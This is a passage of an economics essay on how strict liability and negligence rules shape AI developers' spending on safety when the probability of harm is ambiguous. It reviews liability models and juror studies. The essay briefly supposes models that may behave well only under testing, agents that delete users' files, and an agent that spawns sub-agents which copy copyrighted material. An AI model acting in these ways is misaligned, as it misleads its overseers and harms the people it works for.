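| Alary and colleagues | Limits the loss | One ambiguous outcome, worse than the others taken together | Raises it |
| Alary and colleagues | Lowers every estimate by the same number of points, or the higher ones by fewer | As above; risk aversion weakens with wealth; a dollar is worth more in the ambiguous outcome than on average in the others | Lowers it |
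| Berger | Limits the loss | Care paid a period earlier; aversion to ambiguity constant or weakening as people become better off | Raises it |
| Berger | Lowers every estimate by the same number of points | Care paid earlier; constant aversion to ambiguity | None |
| Berger | Lowers every estimate by the same number of points | Care paid earlier; weakening aversion to ambiguity | Raises it |
| Berger | Lowers the higher estimates by more points | Care paid earlier; constant or weakening aversion | Raises it |

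An AI developer pays for testing and training mostly before release and faces liability later, so Berger's timing probably fits it better. But that timing does not prevent a drop in care in a case like set B, where effort widens the gap between the estimates. In both sets the gap is 20 points at care of 4. It shrinks as care rises in set A, but in set B it grows to about 26 points at care of 6, because the optimistic estimate falls faster than the pessimistic one. Berger considers a widening gap less plausible than a narrowing one, and the 2015 paper gives examples from security, health and climate policy in which effort lowers the average probability and narrows the range of estimates. Franzoni makes a similar distinction. He finds that aversion to ambiguity affects the best choice of liability rule in much the same way as aversion to risk, if "safety and predictability go hand in hand".

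With AI, spending more on a safeguard can increase disagreement about the danger. Before a developer spends anything on a new safeguard, optimists and pessimists about the safeguard may agree that the model is dangerous. After the developer has spent heavily, the optimists think the problem is nearly solved, while the pessimists think it is about as bad as before. Set B describes that disagreement reasonably well. Berger's examples all concern precautions with a longer record.

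### A pessimist who spends too little

Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) brought ambiguity into the standard theory of accidents. "Unilateral" means that only the injurer can take precautions. Teitelbaum used the neo-additive model, with lack of confidence d and pessimism a. Under strict liability, a developer that follows this model minimises

c + [da + (1 − d)p(c)]h.

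When harm is a fixed amount h, the term da doesn't change with care. The developer stops spending where (1 − d)h times the rate at which care lowers the probability equals one. In the running example this gives

c = 5√(1 − d) − 1.

In Teitelbaum's table for fixed harm, care falls from the efficient level of 4 to 3 and then to 1 as ambiguity grows, at every degree of pessimism. The running example gives the same three levels when d is 0, 0.36 and 0.84.

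Pessimism makes no difference to how much the developer spends on precaution, which may seem odd. Suppose a completely pessimistic developer with d = 0.36 has spent 3 million. The estimated probability of harm is 0.25, but the developer gives harm a weight of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52. It acts as if an accident were more likely than not, yet it does not spend a fourth million. That million would lower the estimated probability by five percentage points, but the developer gives the estimate only 64% of the weight. The other 36% goes to an accident that it expects whatever it spends. It therefore values the reduction at 0.64 × 0.05 × 25 = 0.8 million, which is less than the million it would have to spend.

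An optimist with the same d expects no accident in that 36%, so care would again change nothing. Pessimists and optimists with equal confidence therefore choose the same care, although the pessimist is much more worried. Both take too little care because they doubt that it works as well as their estimate implies, whether or not they dislike that doubt.

Teitelbaum's other table covers precautions that also reduce the size of the harm. Efficient care is 5, and a pessimist takes 6.06 or 7.65, depending on the degree of ambiguity. The running example reproduces these figures if the probability stays at 1/(1 + c), the harm becomes 108/(1 + c), and pessimism is 0.78. Care is then 6.06 when d is 0.36 and 7.65 when d is 0.84.

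Here the pessimist's certainty that an accident will happen leads them to spend more, because care reduces the harm an accident does. At a care level of 5, harm falls at a rate of 3 million per extra million spent if an accident is certain, but expected harm falls at a rate of only 1 million on the developer's own estimate. Care therefore exceeds the efficient level whenever pessimism is above one third. An optimist with a = 0.1 and d = 0.36 chooses a care level of 4.42, which is too low.

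The size of the harm can also be ambiguous. Mondello (2013), in *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, applies the neo-additive model to a fuel tank whose explosion could do more or less damage depending on the weather or the time of day. The injurer replaces the average harm with a mixture of the average, the smallest and the largest, and takes too much care if the mixture is above the average. Suppose harm in the running example averages 25 but could be anything from 5 to 105, and d is 0.36. A developer with pessimism of 0.5 treats the harm as 35.8 and spends 4.98. With pessimism of 0.1, it treats the harm as 21.4 and spends 3.63.

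Mondello then combines this with Teitelbaum's ambiguity about the probability, and the two effects work in opposite directions. With d at 0.36 for both, the developer with pessimism of 0.5 gives its probability estimate only 64% of the weight, which reduces 35.8 to 22.9. Its care falls to 3.79, which is slightly too little even though it overestimates the damage.

### Managers who spend too much

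Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo find in *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?* that ambiguity aversion always increases care. In their example, a manager decides how much to spend on precautions, on an oil rig for instance, when the firm will pay for all the damage. Care of x costs x², and the damage is v/x, where v is 1 or 50 with equal probability. A risk-neutral manager minimises x² + 25.5/x and chooses 2.34, the efficient level, while a risk-averse manager chooses 2.55.

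They then make the probability ambiguous. The manager considers two estimates equally credible, a 99% chance that v will be 50 and a 1% chance. The average is still 50%, but under the smooth model the manager now chooses 2.78. A manager who likes risk would choose 1.93 without ambiguity aversion and 1.96 with it, so ambiguity aversion slightly increases care in this case too, but care remains below the efficient level.

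The increase follows from the form v/x. Average v is 49.51 on the pessimistic estimate and 1.49 on the optimistic one, so another unit of care saves 33 times as much on the pessimistic estimate. This is a much stronger version of set A. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo state their result for any damage that falls with care and rises with v, but it also requires that care save more when v is high. In set B, for any care above 1.5, expected liability falls with care on both estimates and is higher on the pessimistic one, yet ambiguity aversion reduces care.

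Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo contrast their finding with a well-known 1990 paper by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, in which uncertainty about liability reduces precaution. The papers disagree partly because they define uncertainty differently. In the 1990 model, more uncertainty about whether a court will find the firm liable also lowers the amount the firm expects to pay, so even a risk-neutral firm spends less on precaution. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo hold the expected payment constant.

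Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo disagree with Teitelbaum mainly because the two papers differ in how care affects the outcome that the decision-maker fears. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo's manager fears large damage, which care reduces a great deal. When harm is fixed, Teitelbaum's injurer fears an accident that care cannot prevent. The choice between the smooth and neo-additive models matters less, because Teitelbaum's pessimist also takes too much care once care can limit the harm.

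*The Efficiency of (strict) Liability Rules revised in Risk and Ambiguity* (Lampach and Spaeter, 2016) changes that last assumption. In its model, a firm knows the official probability of an accident but isn't entirely confident in it. The firm also has its own estimate, which may fall as it spends more on care. Under strict liability, the firm takes too much care if, at the efficient level, extra care reduces its own estimate by more than it reduces the official probability, and too little if it reduces it by less. The firm's confidence in the official probability affects only how far its care departs from the efficient level.

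In the running example, if the official probability is 1/(1 + c) and the firm's own is 1.5/(1 + c), the firm spends 4.59 when it weights the two equally and 4.12 when it puts 90% of the weight on the official one. If its own probability is instead 0.2 + 0.5/(1 + c), it spends 3.33 with equal weights and 3.87 with 90% of the weight on the official one.

Optimism can also raise care in their model. A firm that is optimistic because it believes it can control the danger unusually well finds precautions more worthwhile than a firm that feels helpless. A pessimistic AI developer will therefore not necessarily spend more on safety than one that is optimistic because it trusts its own safety methods.

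There is a little experimental evidence on these predictions. In Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter's *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (2016), people in a laboratory played firms that could invest in preventing an accident. Those who had to pay for the whole loss invested more when the probability of an accident was ambiguous than when they knew it. Contrary to the theory, their degree of optimism had no effect. The higher investment fits the models in which ambiguity increases care, but the precaution in the game was simple, and people could easily have different beliefs about how effective a precaution is for a new technology.

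### Adjusting damages for ambiguity

If ambiguity leads a developer to take the wrong amount of care, a court might correct this, as Teitelbaum suggested, by ordering it to pay more or less than the harm it caused. When harm is fixed, the adjustment is simple in theory. The developer gives the effect of care only 1 − d of its proper weight, so the court divides the harm by 1 − d. In the running example, damages rise from 25 to 39 when d is 0.36 and to 156 when d is 0.84, and care returns to 4 in both cases.

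The court has to know d, which is a fact about the developer's state of mind. Suppose it assumes d = 0.36 and sets damages at 39. A developer that fully trusted its estimate would then spend 5.25, and one with d = 0.84 would spend 1.5.

When care also limits the harm, the court needs to know how pessimistic the developer was as well, because that determines whether damages should go up or down. In the version of the example where efficient care is 5, a developer with pessimism of 0.78 and d = 0.36 should pay 67% of the harm, while one with pessimism of 0.1 and the same d should pay 134%. If courts lowered damages for pessimists, every defendant would have a reason to claim to have been pessimistic.

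A court also could not tell from a developer's estimates whether to raise or lower damages. Under maxmin, to restore care to 4, the court would have to cut damages from 25 to 16.7 for a developer with set A, where the size of the danger is unknown, but double them to 50 for one with set B, where the reach of precautions is unknown. Both developers would report the same probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 at that level of care. If the court made the wrong adjustment, care would move further from 4, falling from 2.54 to 1.89 with set B or rising from 5.12 to 7.66 with set A.

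A court may not be able to infer a developer's attitude to risk and ambiguity from the care it took. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo describe three managers who all choose a care level of 2.55. The first is fairly risk-averse and indifferent to ambiguity, the second is somewhat averse to both, and the third is almost risk-neutral and very averse to ambiguity. If the court assumes it is dealing with the first kind and reduces liability accordingly, so that the high value of v falls from 50 to 38.24, the first manager chooses the efficient level of 2.34, but the third chooses 2.31.

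An error of 0.03 is small, although they take this as a sign that policy is highly sensitive to managers' attitudes. In their example, the court at least knows that care limits the damage, so it reduces liability when it should. The larger errors occur when the court misjudges how the developer thinks its precautions work.

Even a correct adjustment to damages influences a developer's care only if the developer can foresee it, because the developer chooses its care before a court works out the damages from the developer's beliefs. The developer must also be able to pay. A company with assets of 20 can lose only 20, even if damages are 156.

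A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, and it may take too much or too little care even when there is no ambiguity about the probability of harm. Lampach and colleagues consider a firm that loses all its remaining assets after an accident. It maximises (1 − p)(b − c), where b is its assets before spending on care. In the running example, this gives care of √(1 + b) − 1, or 2.32 for a developer with assets of 10. A developer with assets of 28 would spend 4.39, slightly more than the efficient amount, because victims would take any money it had not spent on care if an accident happened. But for most asset levels too low to cover the harm, the developer takes too little care.

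Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo also recommend clearer laws, which would reduce ambiguity about how a court will rule without anyone having to measure attitudes toward ambiguity. But clearer laws would not resolve a developer's uncertainty about whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

### What kind of precaution is it?

None of these models is about AI. Applying them to AI requires judging what the developer would expect each precaution to achieve if its fears were correct.

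Some precautions, such as a filter that refuses dangerous questions about pathogens, mainly lower the probability of harm. How ambiguity aversion changes a developer's spending on the filter depends on what the developer fears. If it fears that more people than expected will try to misuse the model, it will spend more, because a filter that stops a fixed share of attempts will stop more of them in the feared case, as in set A. If it fears that users have found a way around the filter, or that the harm will come from somewhere else entirely, it will spend less, because improving the filter does the least good in the feared case, as in set B. A developer with both fears could spend any amount in between.

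Precautions that limit the severity of harm include keeping copies of files that an agent might delete, restricting what an agent can reach, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release. In most of the models here, ambiguity aversion increases spending on these precautions, provided the developer believes they will work in the accident it fears. Backups should work if an agent deletes files, though perhaps not if it can also delete the backups. A limited first release can reduce both the chance of harm and its extent, so it belongs partly with the filters.

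The neo-additive model implies that a worried developer will also shift its budget between preventing accidents and limiting their damage. In the previous section's example of a rare accident, the estimated probability is one in a thousand, lack of confidence is 0.2 and pessimism is 0.1, so the accident gets a weight of about 2%. Compared with a developer that trusted the estimate, this developer values a given reduction in damage about twenty times as much and a given reduction in probability a fifth less. Even a fairly optimistic developer would therefore shift spending from prevention to backups when it has little confidence in its estimate of a rare accident, and a regulator that looked only at total spending would miss the change.

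Nobody knows how well many precautions against novel failure modes work. A developer may train a model to behave honestly and be unable to tell whether the training changed the model's aims or only its behaviour in tests. Suppose one estimate puts the probability of harm at 1/(1 + c), where c is the developer's spending on care, and another puts it at 0.3 regardless of spending. A maxmin developer raises c to 2.33, where the first estimate also falls to 0.3, and then stops because more spending would not lower the worst-case probability.

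The maxmin developer stops spending at 1 if the fixed estimate is 0.5, and spends almost nothing if it is 0.9. The level of the fixed estimate matters in this case because it determines how much the developer spends before that estimate becomes the worse of the two. A developer that averaged the two estimates would spend 2.54 either way. The maxmin developer spends less on safety the more it fears a danger it thinks it can't reduce, and strict liability gives it no reason to spend more.

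## Does negligence hold up better?

Under strict liability, a developer that fears a danger it cannot reduce has little reason to take precautions. Negligence gives it one, because a developer that meets the due care standard doesn't have to pay even if the accident happens. Several economists have therefore concluded that negligence works better under ambiguity. Their case is strong if courts know how much care is enough, but for a novel failure mode, a court would have to work that out from the same limited evidence as the developer.

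### The cliff at the due care standard

In the running example, which uses invented numbers, a developer's expected costs jump from $4 million to about $9 million if it spends just less than the efficient standard of $4 million on care. Ambiguity changes how large this jump looks to the developer, but the jump still occurs at $4 million of care.

| What the developer believes | Care under strict liability | Lowest cost of falling short under negligence | Care under negligence |
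|---|---|---|---|
| Probability is 1/(1 + c) | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Set A, danger of unknown size (maxmin) | 5.12 | 11.5 | 4 |
| Set B, precautions of unknown reach (maxmin) | 2.54 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Probability is 1/(1 + c), or 90% whatever it spends (maxmin) | 0.11 | 22.6 | 4 |
| Probability is half of 1/(1 + c) | 2.54 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Probability is a fifth of 1/(1 + c) | 1.24 | 3.5 | 1.24 |

Under negligence, the developers with sets A and B only have to compare 4 with a figure above 11, and no longer have to judge what spending another million on care would achieve. The developer that fears a 90% chance of harm that it cannot control has the strongest reason to comply, even though it expects its precautions to achieve nothing.

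A developer can underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of almost four and still meet the standard. If it thinks the probability is some fraction q of the court's figure at every level of care, it expects falling short to cost at least 10√q − 1. That is less than the cost of meeting the standard, which is 4, only if q is below one quarter.

Teitelbaum's table for negligence shows the same pattern. Every injurer in it takes due care except an optimist facing a high degree of ambiguity. The running example reproduces this with the neo-additive model if the optimist puts no extra weight on the worst outcome. When its lack of confidence is d = 0.36, such a developer would spend 3 under strict liability but spends 4 under negligence, because taking less than due care would cost it 7. When d = 0.84, it ignores the standard and spends 1, because it then expects total costs of 3, less than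 the 4 it would spend to comply. Raising its pessimism from zero to just 0.05 would increase those expected costs to 4.05 and make it comply.

All this assumes that a negligent developer pays for every accident. Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan pointed out in the 1980s that courts usually require the negligence to have caused the harm. A developer that spent 3 instead of 4 would then owe compensation only for accidents that the fourth million would have prevented. Its expected liability would be 5% of 25, or 1.25. Liability would rise gradually, instead of jumping, as spending fell below 4. A developer that thought the danger half as great as the court did would spend 2.54, the same as under strict liability.

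The maxmin developers with sets A and B would still spend 4. They now owe most if precautions turn out to work well, so they plan for that case. In practice, a court may be unable to tell whether one more round of testing would have prevented a particular AI accident. If it gives victims the benefit of the doubt, liability again jumps as soon as a developer falls short of the required care. If it gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, liability may not even rise gradually with the shortfall.

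### Precautions that a court cannot see

Victims can often take precautions too, and courts see only some of what either side does. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) extends Teitelbaum's analysis to this case. In their model, each side chooses a level of care that a court can check and an action that it cannot. On an oil rig, a court might be able to check the safety equipment but not the quality of the cement. With an AI developer, it might be able to check how many tests the developer ran but not how seriously its staff took the results.

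In Chakravarty and Kelsey's main model, care reduces the damage from an accident but does not change its probability. They ask how people who do not know the probability of a loss could know how care affects it. The question is fair, but the assumption excludes cases like set B, in which ambiguity about how care affects the probability leads to too little care.

Under strict liability, the victim takes no care because the injurer pays for everything. The injurer takes too much care if it is pessimistic and too little if it is optimistic. Under negligence, the injurer meets the standard unless it is extremely optimistic, and the victim has a reason to be careful because it now bears the loss. In one example, the damage is 1 minus the two sides' combined care, and care of x costs x². If the probability of an accident is one half, each side should choose care of 0.25. Suppose the injurer gives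 its own probability estimate 64% of the weight (d = 0.36). Under strict liability, a completely pessimistic injurer chooses 0.34 and a completely optimistic one chooses 0.16, while under negligence both types of injurer choose 0.25. The optimist would fall short of the standard only if it gave its own estimate less than 13% of the weight (d above 0.87).

Falling short of the standard of care costs the injurer more here than in Teitelbaum's model, because the victim then expects compensation and stops taking care, which increases the damage the injurer must pay for. Users of an AI agent could similarly keep fewer backups if they expected the developer to pay for lost files.

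Chakravarty and Kelsey warn that negligence is robust in the neo-additive model but not in the smooth one. In the running example it is still robust, at least for developers that dislike ambiguity. With either belief set, these developers value their liability at no less than its average, so falling short of due care costs them at least 9.

Negligence does worse when some actions are hidden. An injurer that has met the standard pays nothing for accidents, so it has no reason to take hidden precautions such as using good cement. Strict liability gives the injurer that reason but gives the victim no reason to take care. Without ambiguity, splitting the loss does not help, because if the injurer pays 60% and the victim 40%, neither gets the full benefit of its own efforts.

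Chakravarty and Kelsey's solution is to add punitive damages. The victim normally bears the loss if the injurer took due care. But if the loss exceeds a threshold so high that both sides must have behaved badly in ways the court could not see, the injurer pays the victim for the loss plus a fine. The pessimistic injurer fears that the victim will be careless, so it avoids any hidden action that could trigger the fine. The victim, also pessimistic, expects to receive nothing. Each therefore behaves as if it would bear the whole loss, which would be impossible if both gave the fine the same probability.

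The fine has to match the injurer's aversion to ambiguity, which a court would struggle to measure. Chakravarty and Kelsey argue that even too small a fine would be an improvement, though too large a fine could make the injurer close the business. Courts may also limit the amount. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US Supreme Court limited punitive damages to about $500 million, down from an original award of about $5 billion.

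The threshold is harder to apply to AI. In the model, the size of the loss reveals how the two sides behaved. But a novel AI failure could cause enormous losses even if everyone had been careful, and the rule would then punish them for bad luck. And if the loss alone would bankrupt a developer, the developer would have no reason to fear an additional fine.

### The court needs the probability too

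In these models the court sets the standard at efficient care. Judge Learned Hand described the calculation in a 1947 case about a sunken barge, where he wrote that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Chakravarty and Kelsey justify giving the court a probability by suggesting that the court may have seen many similar accidents, while the injurer has seen none. They concede that one could argue for having the court face ambiguity too.

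A court with no record of similar accidents would have to choose between estimates such as those in set A. It would set the standard at 2.54 if it accepted the lower estimate and at 5.12 if it accepted the higher one. The developer would obey in either case. A developer that believed the probability to be 1/(1 + c) would obey any standard up to 9, more than twice the efficient level, because defying it would cost at least 9. The sharp drop in liability at the standard protects society from the developer's mistakes, but it also leads the developer to comply when the court sets the wrong standard.

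Strict liability relies on the developer's estimate instead. If the developer knew that the probability was 1/(1 + c), it would spend 4 whatever the court believed. Under negligence with a standard of 2.54, the same developer would stop at 2.54, even if its own tests showed that more care was worthwhile. So the better rule depends partly on whether the developer or the court has the better estimate. For deleted files, a court could use logs and independent tests, and might correct an overconfident developer. For help with biological weapons, the developer probably knows more than the court about its own model, though neither knows much about the danger.

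Developers and the public may also hold different beliefs about the danger, a point Mondello (2016) emphasises in *The Negligence Rule Specificity under Radical Uncertainty*. Under strict liability, an injurer rich enough to pay compensates the victims in full, so the efficient level of care does not depend on how large the victims fear the danger is. Under negligence, the victims bear the loss if the injurer meets the standard of care, and the injurer bears it otherwise. The authorities can therefore derive one standard from the injurer's beliefs and another from the victims', and Mondello finds no rational way to choose between them. If the developer accepted the lower estimate in set A and the public the higher one, the two standards would be 2.54 and 5.12.

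A reasonable argument for 5.12 is that victims bear the loss once the developer complies. Strict liability also appears to succeed partly because of how the model defines efficiency. If a wildly optimistic developer spends almost nothing on care, the model still treats that care as optimal because the victims expect full compensation, even though money cannot fully compensate people who die.

Mondello's 2013 paper considers courts that disagree with regulators. In France, Italy and most other European countries, administrative courts can revise a regulator's decision, so a court may find fault with an operator that did everything the regulator asked. In the model, this possibility makes the operator less confident in the official estimate of the damage. A pessimistic operator, which takes too much care under strict liability, takes even more under negligence, and an optimistic one, which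 takes too little, takes even less. Mondello concludes that strict liability and negligence cannot be ranked, because outsiders don't know how optimistic an operator is.

The results support a stronger conclusion than that. Strict liability gets closer to efficient care in both of these cases, although which rule produces more care depends on the firm's optimism.

The results themselves are doubtful, however, because they imply that a pessimist spends more than the standard requires even when the court never makes a mistake. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so it would gain nothing from the extra care. Occasional mistakes by the court would make little difference. Suppose that in the running example a developer that spends 4 still has a 10% chance of having to pay. Its total cost rises from 4 to 4.5, far less than the 9 it would cost to fall short. Another dollar of care would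 save it only ten cents, so it would still spend 4.

### When nobody knows the standard in advance

A developer may also not know what the court will require. Suppose it believes the standard lies between 3 and 6. A maxmin developer assumes the court will require more care than it has taken, unless it has spent 6. Its worst-case cost is therefore 6 if it spends 6 and at least 9 if it spends less, so it spends 6. This wastes some money compared with a known standard of 4, and raises the total of care and expected harm from 9 to 9.57.

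Wider ambiguity has the opposite effect. If the standard could be as high as 10, the developer must spend 10 to be certain of meeting it. That is more than the total of 9 it would pay if it treated itself as strictly liable and spent 4 on precaution. If it has set B and thinks the standard could be as high as 12, it spends 2.54. The cliff no longer influences its decision, and all the problems of strict liability return.

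In 1986, Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied how uncertain standards affect firms that know the probabilities and care only about expected costs. They identified two opposing effects. A firm that falls short of the standard may escape liability, which lowers its incentive to take care. But each additional precaution improves its chance of escaping liability, which raises the incentive. If a developer thinks every standard between 3 and 6 is equally likely, the second effect is stronger and the developer spends 6, as the maxmin developer does.

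The first effect is stronger if extra care does little to reduce the chance of liability. Suppose the standard is equally likely to be 2 or 8. A developer that spends anywhere from 2 to just under 8 has the same 50% chance of liability. Its cheapest choice is 2.54, with a total expected cost of 6.1, so it spends less than the efficient 4. A maxmin developer would spend 8. The same vague law could therefore lead one company to spend too little and another to spend twice the efficient amount.

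Companies have their own reasons to want clear rules. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that legal uncertainty makes firms worse off if larger violations bring a higher chance of enforcement or a heavier penalty. The maxmin developer that spends 6 million would save 2 million if it learned that the standard was 4 million. It would save more if the standard were 3 million, so it has a reason to want a lenient standard as well as a clear one.

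### What could fix a standard of care for AI?

Courts rarely calculate efficient care from scratch, and they look partly at what others in the industry do. Custom gives a developer a definite standard to follow, but in the United States it is only evidence of reasonable care. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. Custom is also most informative when it comes from long experience. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to keep their models from helping with biological weapons. These safeguards are a kind of custom, but there is no accident record to show whether they are adequate.

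A developer's own safety framework is more specific. It sets out which tests the company will run and what safeguards it will add if a model shows dangerous abilities. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers of frontier models to publish such a framework and follow it. A court could use a failure to follow the framework as evidence of negligence. But if the court treated the framework as the legal standard of care, each company would set the level of care below which it is liable, and would have a reason to promise less.

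Statutes can set a minimum standard of care. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, while obeying it usually does not prove that the developer was careful enough. Such a law therefore raises only the bottom of the range of possible standards. If a new law narrowed the range from between 3 and 6 to between 4 and 6, the maxmin developer would still spend 6. To change its choice, the law would have to lower the top of the range, for instance by exempting a developer that spent 4 from liability. That exemption would restore the cliff, and lawmakers might put it in the wrong place.

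Codes of practice are more detailed and easier to revise than statutes. The European Union published one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, and developers can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. But a developer that follows a code may still have to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies strict liability to products released from 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that the product was defective, which depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect, so courts still have to decide what standard applies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

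Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care and trace how the choices of developers, companies that adapted the model, and users contributed to the harm. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them, and the user's request was too general to make the user an obvious culprit. Under Mukherjee and Chang's method, the court would examine the limits that people did or did not build into the agent. That helps to establish what the developer did, but not how many limits would have been enough, which still depends on how likely the harm was.

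### How jurors divide the fault

In the basic model, a negligent developer pays for the whole harm. In most American courts a jury can divide the fault among several parties, which may reduce the developer's share. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an agent that deleted business data.

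The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI system and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault at least once. The experimenters then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the deploying company. Much of this was arithmetic, since a juror who scales up the remaining shares to reach 100% gives everyone a little more. But in 27% of cases, victims or users received more blame than this scaling would explain. One participant had originally given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%. Without the system, the participant gave the victim 25% and the user 45%, and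 cut the company's share to 30%.

A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm has less to lose by falling short of the standard of care. In the running example, a developer that expects to pay 40% would still spend the 4 needed to meet the standard, because the cheapest way of falling short would cost it 5.3. At 20%, that cost drops to 3.5, so the developer would fall short and spend only 1.24 on precaution. The threshold is a share of one quarter. It is the same for a developer that underestimates the danger, because that reduces its expected liability in the same way. The two effects multiply, so a developer that expects to pay 40% and thinks the danger is half as great as the court does would also fall short.

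The size of these shares may be hard to predict. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When participants said that more of these conditions applied to one party than to another, they usually gave that party at least as much fault. But when they gave identical answers about two parties, the shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, which might make their decisions more consistent.

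Nguyen and colleagues also tested another kind of cliff, based on percentages of fault. In some states, for example, a victim who bears half the fault recovers nothing. Participants who learned of such a rule, and could see what each party would pay, moved their verdict across the threshold in only 3.9% of judgments, compared with 2.3% in a group that heard only about rules without a cliff. Those who crossed it did not mention the money. One cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

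Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. The victim could then collect the whole award, reduced for the victim's own fault, from either of them. Suppose a jury assigns half the fault to the victim and a quarter each to the developer and user. If the user has no money, the developer would pay 50% of the harm instead of 25%, which in the running example would again give it a clear reason to take due care. The proposal would not help when jurors shift the system's blame only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

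## Who should bear the uncertainty that care cannot remove?

In the running example, a developer that spends the efficient amount on care, $4 million, still has a 20% chance of causing $25 million in harm. Under belief set A, where the size of the danger is unknown, that chance could be 10% or 30%, and more care would reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. The developer bears the remaining uncertainty under strict liability, while the people who might be harmed bear it under negligence. Insurance can transfer it to someone else for a price.

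### What the doubt costs

Luigi Franzoni built a model to find out who can carry it most cheaply. He circulated it in 2015, and the published version is Franzoni (2017), in *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty*. He had toxic harms such as asbestos in mind, where scientists may disagree about how often exposure causes disease. Each party counts its expected loss plus a premium for uncertainty:

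premium = ½ρp(1 − p)L² + ½θσ²L².

L is the loss the party would bear, p is its average estimate of the probability, and σ² is the variance of its estimates. The first term is a risk premium, which would remain if everyone knew p, and ρ is the party's aversion to risk. The second term is the ambiguity premium from the smooth model, and θ is the party's aversion to ambiguity.

To isolate ambiguity, suppose the developer and a single victim are both indifferent to risk (ρ = 0), hold set A and have θ = 0.2, with amounts in millions. At care of 4, the ambiguity premium on the whole loss is about 0.6. Because the formula squares the loss, a party that bears half of it has a quarter of the premium, so splitting the loss equally halves the total premium.

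### Damages below the harm

Franzoni's best-known result follows from that square. Under strict liability with full compensation, the developer bears all the uncertainty. If the court cuts damages from 25 to 24, the developer's premium at care of 4 falls by $49,000 and the victim's rises by only $1,000. In the model, some reduction is therefore worthwhile whenever the developer minds uncertainty at all.

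Lower damages also weaken the developer's reason to take care, which limits how far the court should reduce them. In the example, the best compromise is an award of about 20, which lowers care from 4.5 to 3.9 and the total of care, expected harm and premiums from 9.56 to 9.44.

That saves about 1% but leaves the victim bearing a fifth of the loss. Franzoni sets fairness aside because an up-front payment between the parties could deal with it, but nobody makes such payments to strangers whom an AI model might harm. The result also depends on the smooth model, in which a small uncompensated loss causes the victim almost no worry. Franzoni shows in an appendix that under the neo-additive model, where even a small loss can worry a pessimist a lot, full compensation can be best if victims are much more pessimistic than the injurer.

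### A stricter standard, or a looser one

Because the victim bears all the uncertainty under negligence, the court should take the victim's doubts into account when it sets the standard of care. Franzoni finds that the victim's ambiguity aversion raises the standard only if care narrows the range of the victim's estimates of the probability of harm as well as lowering their average.

With set A, more care lowers the average estimate and brings the estimates closer together, and the best standard rises from 4 to 4.5. With set B, where the reach of precautions is unknown, more care lowers the average estimate but pushes the estimates further apart, and the best standard falls to 3.4. Victims who doubt that a safeguard works would therefore be entitled to less of it. This makes sense for someone who pays for the safeguard, as a driver pays for airbags in the price of the car. It is harder to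 defend for bystanders, who would get none of the money the developer saved.

### Choosing between the rules

If both sides take the right amount of care under either rule, the choice depends on who minds the uncertainty less. Strict liability is better when the developer minds it less, either because it is less averse to uncertainty or because it has more precise estimates. Strict liability is also better when both sides mind it equally, because a court can then split the loss by awarding reduced damages. A court cannot do this under negligence, since a careful developer pays nothing.

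| Rule (set A, θ = 0.2 for everyone) | Care | Who bears the loss | Total cost, with premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, damages of 25 | 4.5 | Developer | 9.56 |
| Strict liability, damages of 20 | 3.9 | Developer 20, victim 5 | 9.44 |
| Negligence, one victim | 4.5 | Victim | 9.56 |
| Negligence, 1,000 victims sharing the harm equally | 4.0 | Victims | 9.00 |

With a single victim, negligence becomes the cheaper rule only when the victim's aversion falls below about 0.15, three quarters of the developer's.

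The last row of the table shows the main exception. If a thousand people each lose $25,000, each person's premium is a millionth of the original, and all the premiums together are a thousandth of it. Franzoni proves that negligence is always the better rule if enough people share the harm, however strong their aversion.

But "enough" may be a very large number. The table gives everyone the same θ, but an ordinary household minds losing a given sum far more than a company does. Franzoni cites estimates from car insurance that put households' risk aversion between 0.002 and 0.008 per dollar. At the lower figure, someone with a 20% chance of losing $250 would pay a premium of $10 to avoid the risk. If 100,000 people shared the $25 million harm, their premiums would total $1 million, more than the developer's $0.6 million. If a million people shared it, the total would be only $100,000.

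The theorem also assumes that the harm to each victim shrinks as the number of victims grows. That is plausible when an AI agent gets a million small purchases wrong. In a pandemic, more victims means more deaths, and the harm to each person who dies is no smaller.

### A cost or a mistake?

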